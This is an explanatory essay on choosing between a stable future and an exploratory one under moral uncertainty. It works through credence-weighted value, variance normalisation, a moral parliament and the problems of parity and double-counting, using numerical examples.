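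The bill is an unusually easy case because the friends have compared sums before and can check this one with a calculator, whereas nobody has a record of correct answers about what makes a future good. The philosopher Adam Elga also points out that people who disagree about something like abortion usually disagree about many connected questions. Each may therefore have reasons, apart from the dispute itself, to doubt that the other is equally reliable. A welfarist who thinks a perfectionist is wrong about art, equality and the monument built by labourers might not regard her as a peer on the value of knowledge. That can be reasonable, but it also gives stubborn people an easy way to dismiss anyone who disagrees with them.

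A conciliatory strategist still shouldn't copy her credences from a survey. Fifty philosophers who hold a view because they studied with the same teacher provide much less evidence than fifty who reached it independently. Bourget and Chalmers decline to treat their survey results as a guide to the truth because it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. Among people who answered in both 2009 and 2020, support for most positions moved by less than two percentage points. Individual changes may have cancelled out, but eleven more years of argument evidently didn't bring the group much closer to agreement.

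Conciliation can also undermine itself, because if informed philosophers disagree about whether to conciliate, a conciliatory person should become less confident that conciliation is right. A moderate position seems best. Disagreement among careful people is a good reason to avoid near-certainty, but it doesn't determine exactly how confident to be. Even a steadfast strategist may be only half convinced of her own view, and then she needs a way to take the alternatives into account.

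### Four methods applied to one choice

Imagine a strategist who gives welfarism a credence of 0.5, perfectionism 0.3 and the epistemic-growth view 0.2. She must choose between a stable future, in which people live comfortably but learn little, and an exploratory one. Each score below runs from 0, for extinction, to 1, for the best future that people could achieve by the standards of that view:

| View | Credence | Stable future | Exploratory future |
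|---|---|---|---|
| Welfarist | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Perfectionist | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Epistemic-growth | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The simplest method is to follow the most likely view. She gives welfarism the highest credence, so she chooses the stable future. This avoids comparing welfare with knowledge, but the answer depends on how she divides up the views. If she splits welfarism into hedonism at 0.2, desire theory at 0.1 and objective list theory at 0.2, perfectionism becomes the most likely single view and she should choose the exploratory future, even though neither the futures nor her beliefs have changed. The method also ignores how much is at stake, so a 51 per cent credence in a view on which the choice hardly matters would outweigh a 49 per cent credence in one on which it matters enormously.

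*Credence-weighted value* takes the stakes into account. She multiplies each score by her credence in the view and adds the results, just as expected value combines outcomes under ordinary uncertainty:

- stable future: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.49
- exploratory future: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.67

The exploratory future scores higher overall, although she thinks welfarism is as likely as the other two views together, because it is only 0.2 worse than the stable future on welfarism but 0.4 and 0.8 better on the others. If she kept the other two views in the same proportion, she would need a credence in welfarism above about 74 per cent to prefer the stable future. The strategist who began at 90 per cent and conciliated to 70 would therefore switch from the stable future to the exploratory one.

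This calculation treats the distance from extinction to the best future as equally important on all three views, which the table doesn't justify. Each row of scores uses a different scale, and the strategist has added them without a way to convert between them. Suppose she decides that more is at stake on the welfarist view, because a welfarist's 0.2 represents billions of people suffering from anxiety and failure. The welfarist part of the calculation favours the stable future by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the other two parts favour the exploratory one by 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.28. The ranking therefore reverses if she multiplies the welfarist scores by more than 2.8. At a factor of 3, the stable future gets 1.29 and the exploratory one 1.27.

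Normalisation puts different views' scores on a common scale. *Variance normalisation*, which Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord have defended, makes the scores equally spread out on every view, so that no view gets more influence just because its scores are bigger numbers. The strategist divides each view's scores by their standard deviation, which is the square root of their variance (the average squared distance from the mean).

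If she applies this only to the two futures on offer, the result is a tie. With only two options, the gap is always two standard deviations, whatever its original size, so the welfarist half of her credence exactly balances the other half. Adding more futures restores some information about strength of preference. If she adds extinction at 0 and each view's best future at 1, the gap between the stable and exploratory futures is about 0.53 standard deviations on the welfarist view, 1.05 on the perfectionist view and 1.76 on the epistemic-growth view. Weighting these gaps by her credences gives 0.27 in favour of stability and 0.67 in favour of exploration.

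The answer now depends on which futures are on the list. Suppose she adds a future full of torture, which a welfarist scores at −4. The welfarist scores become much more spread out, so the gap between the stable and exploratory futures shrinks from 0.53 to about 0.11 standard deviations. Welfarists would lose influence over the choice between those two futures because they care so much about avoiding a different one. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, recommends keeping the same normalisation for every decision, because a method that changes with the options can lead a person to choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A.

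A *moral parliament* avoids the exchange rate altogether. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested that a person who is uncertain should imagine delegates for each view, in proportion to her credence in it, who negotiate over what she should do. In this case there are 50 welfarists, 30 perfectionists and 20 delegates for the growth of knowledge. If they can't agree, suppose that a lottery gives each future a 50 per cent chance. Now somebody proposes a compromise, a mostly stable society with protected research and free criticism:

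| Delegates | Expected score from the lottery | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Welfarist | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Perfectionist | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Epistemic-growth | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Every delegate prefers the compromise to the lottery, and they can agree on it without comparing a unit of welfare with a unit of knowledge. The compromise scores 0.66 in the credence-weighted calculation, just below the exploratory future, so the two methods lead to different choices.

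However, the deal depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. If the stable future were the default, the welfarists would expect 0.8 without a deal, so they would reject the compromise. Groups that bargain over galaxies have a real default, such as a war that either side might lose, but a person who imagines the delegates in her head has to invent one. Her choice affects the result as much as an exchange rate would.

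### A safe plan and an ambitious one

Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much normalisation can matter in "No Easy Eutopia", one of the essays in MacAskill's collection. They compare two plans by the chance of each outcome:

| Plan | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0 |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0 | 20% | 10% |

A eutopia is a future at least 90 per cent as good as the best feasible one. The common-sense utopia is a very pleasant society that stays within our solar system. The evaluator divides her credence equally among three utilitarian views. On the first, value has no upper or lower limit. On the second, it has both. On the third, it has an upper limit but no lower one, so suffering can always make things worse. They give these illustrative scores:

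| View | Worst future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Both limits | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Upper limit only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The common-sense utopia is almost worthless on the first view because it leaves the other galaxies unused.

If we take the scores as they stand, the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view. If we also treat eutopia and dystopia as the best and worst feasible futures, the safety-focused plan is worth about 0.53 and the upside-focused plan about −333. The upside-focused plan is far worse than extinction, and nearly all of its negative value comes from a 10 per cent chance of dystopia, as scored by a view with one-third credence.

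Moorhouse and MacAskill also look for points on which pairs of views agree. The first and third views both let suffering add up without limit, so they plausibly agree about how bad the worst future is. To make their scores for that future match, we multiply every score on the first view by 10,000. The second and third views plausibly agree about good futures, so we leave their scores unchanged. With the same plans and the same three credences, the safety-focused plan is now worth about 167 and the upside-focused plan about 1,667, which reverses their ranking.

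Variance normalisation makes the two plans nearly equal, with the safety-focused plan slightly better under Moorhouse and MacAskill's assumptions. The result depends on how likely we assume each outcome is before considering the plans. If we weight all four outcomes equally when measuring the spread, the upside-focused plan scores about 0.46 and the safety-focused plan about 0.35.

They reject the first scale, and others that fix the same best or worst future for everybody, with an argument from astronomy. In about the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe people might affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On the view without limits, this made the best feasible future a billion times better. If that future must always score 1, everything smaller falls to a billionth of its former score. It seems absurd that a person who learned some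 astronomy would then have to stop caring about that view when choosing between hospitals.

All three of these views are utilitarian and disagree only about how value adds up. Pairwise comparison can also work for some forms of perfectionism. The perfectionist who accepted every welfare score and added 50 points for discoveries agrees with a hedonist about the value of comfort, so the two share a scale. A hedonist shares no scale with someone who thinks only the growth of knowledge matters, because they disagree about every unit of value. Any exchange rate between two views becomes more arbitrary as they have less in common.

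Despite these difficulties, MacAskill concludes in draft work that uncertainty between moral views should make suffering count perhaps four to ten times as much as happiness. A different normalisation would give a different range, so anyone who uses such a figure needs to say how they reached it.

### Views with unlimited stakes

The comparisons that Moorhouse and MacAskill find most plausible make the gap between extinction and the best feasible future larger on the view without limits than on the others, which gives that view more influence than its credence suggests. Suppose our strategist gives only 1 per cent credence to a hedonism without limits, on which the stable future is better by 0.2, and multiplies its stakes by 1,000. This hedonism then adds 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 2 to the case for stability, about seven times what perfectionism and the epistemic-growth view together add to the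 case for exploration.

This affects practical choices about what to work on. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and that the future will then be 10 per cent as good as it could be. Removing all the danger would add 0.2 × 10, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 90, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. But someone who thinks value has a low limit might score a pleasant, ordinary future at 80 per cent. Removing the danger would then add 0.2 × 80 and perfecting the future would add 0.8 × 20, which are both 16 per cent. Safety leaders' enthusiasm for "better futures" may therefore depend partly on which kind of view they hold.

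A strategist who thinks value has an upper limit can still be hard to satisfy. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, ours can add only a tiny fraction of the total. Over such a small range, value rises almost in proportion to resources, as it would with no limit. The limit could instead apply only to what humanity adds, with separate limits for good and bad things. If one excellent solar system is then enough to get more than halfway to the upper limit, one terrible solar system can cancel half of everything humanity could achieve. The part of the universe we can affect has about 10²² stars, so that loss could happen with only one part in 10²² going wrong.

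Knowledge often has lower stakes than welfare on these comparisons, because the value of completing science has a ceiling and the total view sets no ceiling on welfare. But if the growth of knowledge has absolute priority, even a one-in-a-million credence in this view would decide every choice that affected growth. We have seen good reasons to reject absolute priority, but few people could put its probability at exactly zero. The same is true of absolute priority for preventing suffering. If a strategist included both views at full strength, the sum would contain two infinite terms that may conflict, and it would give no answer.

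She could avoid this by normalising, which scales any view's stakes down to a finite size, or by using the parliament, where a view with 1 per cent of the credence has one delegate in a hundred. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention another possible reply. Before anyone knew how large the universe was, supporters of a view that puts no upper limit on value would have wanted influence mostly in worlds where people could create even more value than in ours. In exchange, they would gladly have given up their influence in smaller worlds, and ours might be one of those. This reply is ingenious, but it depends on a trade that nobody actually agreed to.

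### Futures that don't fit one scale

All the methods so far assume that the value of the two futures can be expressed in numbers under each view. The philosopher Ruth Chang denies that this is always possible. She thinks two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal.

A small improvement can show whether two futures are equally good or just hard to compare. Suppose you can't say whether the stable or the exploratory future is better. If they were exactly equal, making everyone in the stable future slightly happier would make that future better. But many people would still find the choice just as hard, because the two futures are good in such different ways. On Chang's account, a person in this position can rationally choose either future by committing to one of the values involved. A civilisation could then reasonably commit to putting the growth of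 knowledge first, but others wouldn't have to share that commitment.

Critics reply that one future may really be better even though we can't tell which, or that "better" may be too vague to give an answer. If we just don't know which is better, further inquiry could help, and we can still reasonably act on credence-weighted value in the meantime. The small improvement can't decide between these explanations, since people who didn't know which future was better would still be undecided after it.

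Larry Temkin raises a more serious problem by arguing that the value of an outcome may depend on what we compare it with. One future could then be better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first. No list of scores can represent such a circle, because each number would have to be higher than itself. Most of his examples involve trading a little quality of life for many more people, a choice that long-run strategists face. Many philosophers would rather reject one of the intuitions behind the circle than accept the circle.

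Even when a strategist's preferences don't run in a circle, treating futures as on a par can leave her worse off. Suppose she has a plan for a stable future with good hospitals. She finds an exploratory plan on a par with it and switches. Later somebody offers her a stable future with worse hospitals. She finds that on a par with the exploratory plan too, and switches again. Both choices were permissible, but she has ended up with something plainly worse than what she had. To avoid this she has to remember what she has already turned down, which may be hard for a government whose members change every few years.

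### Counting knowledge twice

Knowledge can enter the calculation in more than one place. Objective list theorists count it as part of wellbeing, so some of the exploratory future's 0.6 on the welfarist row may come from what its citizens understand. This overlap is not in itself a mistake, since the rows describe rival views, which can value the same thing for different reasons.

Counting the same understanding twice becomes a mistake when someone adds the values together within one view. Suppose a strategist scores the exploratory future at 0.5 for comfort and 0.1 for its citizens' understanding, then adds another 0.1 because discovery is good in itself. If the second 0.1 is for the same understanding, she has counted it twice. She can fairly add something for discovery only if she believes it has value beyond what it contributes to anyone's life, as with the observatory's archive that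 nobody will ever read.

The epistemic-growth view creates a larger problem. Many of its defenders treat growth only as a working target for helping people. They are then welfarists, and their 0.2 doesn't belong on a separate row. If the strategist moves it to welfarism, her credences become 0.7 and 0.3:

- stable future: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65
- exploratory future: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.63

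The stable future now wins, but she has dropped a good argument. If a society that stops learning can't find its own mistakes, its people are likely to fare worse than she first assumed, and she should count this in the welfarist score. Lowering the stable future's score there from 0.8 to 0.75 reduces its total to about 0.62, which puts the exploratory future ahead again. So the apparent disagreement about values is partly a disagreement about how often contented societies run into problems they can't solve. We can learn something about that from history and experiments, but not about how to trade welfare for knowledge.

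Before assigning credences, it is worth asking supporters of knowledge growth whether they would still want it if it made nobody better off. Only those who answer yes hold a view that needs a separate credence.

### Choosing without a settled scale

A strategist who can't fix the exchange rate between knowledge and welfare can still reject plans that fail on every view, such as a stable order that suppresses research without making anyone safer or happier. But few choices are at least as good as the alternatives on every view. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* makes this point about vegetarianism, which some people recommend as the safe choice because nobody thinks it wrong to avoid meat. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat still has a reason to eat it, if only because she enjoys it, so on her view giving it up is a loss. Similarly, a hedonist may have no objection to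 a new telescope and still think the money should have gone to a hospital.

Her result is more useful if she reports the point at which it would change. With "Explore, unless welfare's stakes deserve more than 2.8 times the weight I gave them", a critic can see what to dispute, which a bare total of 0.67 doesn't show. If everyone involved would accept a factor between 0.5 and 2, they can agree to explore without settling on a number. If their range runs from 1 to 10, she can't use these scores to choose between the two futures.

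A wide range can still favour a third option. These are the credence-weighted totals for the two futures and for the compromise that the delegates accepted:

| Factor applied to welfare scores | Stable | Exploratory | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 2.8 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.09 | 1.87 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 4.09 | 3.37 | 4.04 |

The compromise is best for any factor between about 1.1 and 7.8, and it is only slightly worse than the best option in the first and last rows. A strategist who has no idea whether the right factor is 1 or 10 has a good reason to choose it.

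The compromise is attractive here because the invented scores make it nearly as good as each side's favourite. In a real society, the best scientists might leave for easier work even if research were formally protected, and the growth of knowledge would then deserve a score much lower than 0.6. Some decisions also allow no compromise. A probe, for example, either leaves for another galaxy or stays at home. When such a decision can wait, the lack of a settled scale for comparing knowledge and welfare is one more reason to keep options open, as in a viatopia. When it can't, the strategist has to choose an exchange rate between them and should state it.
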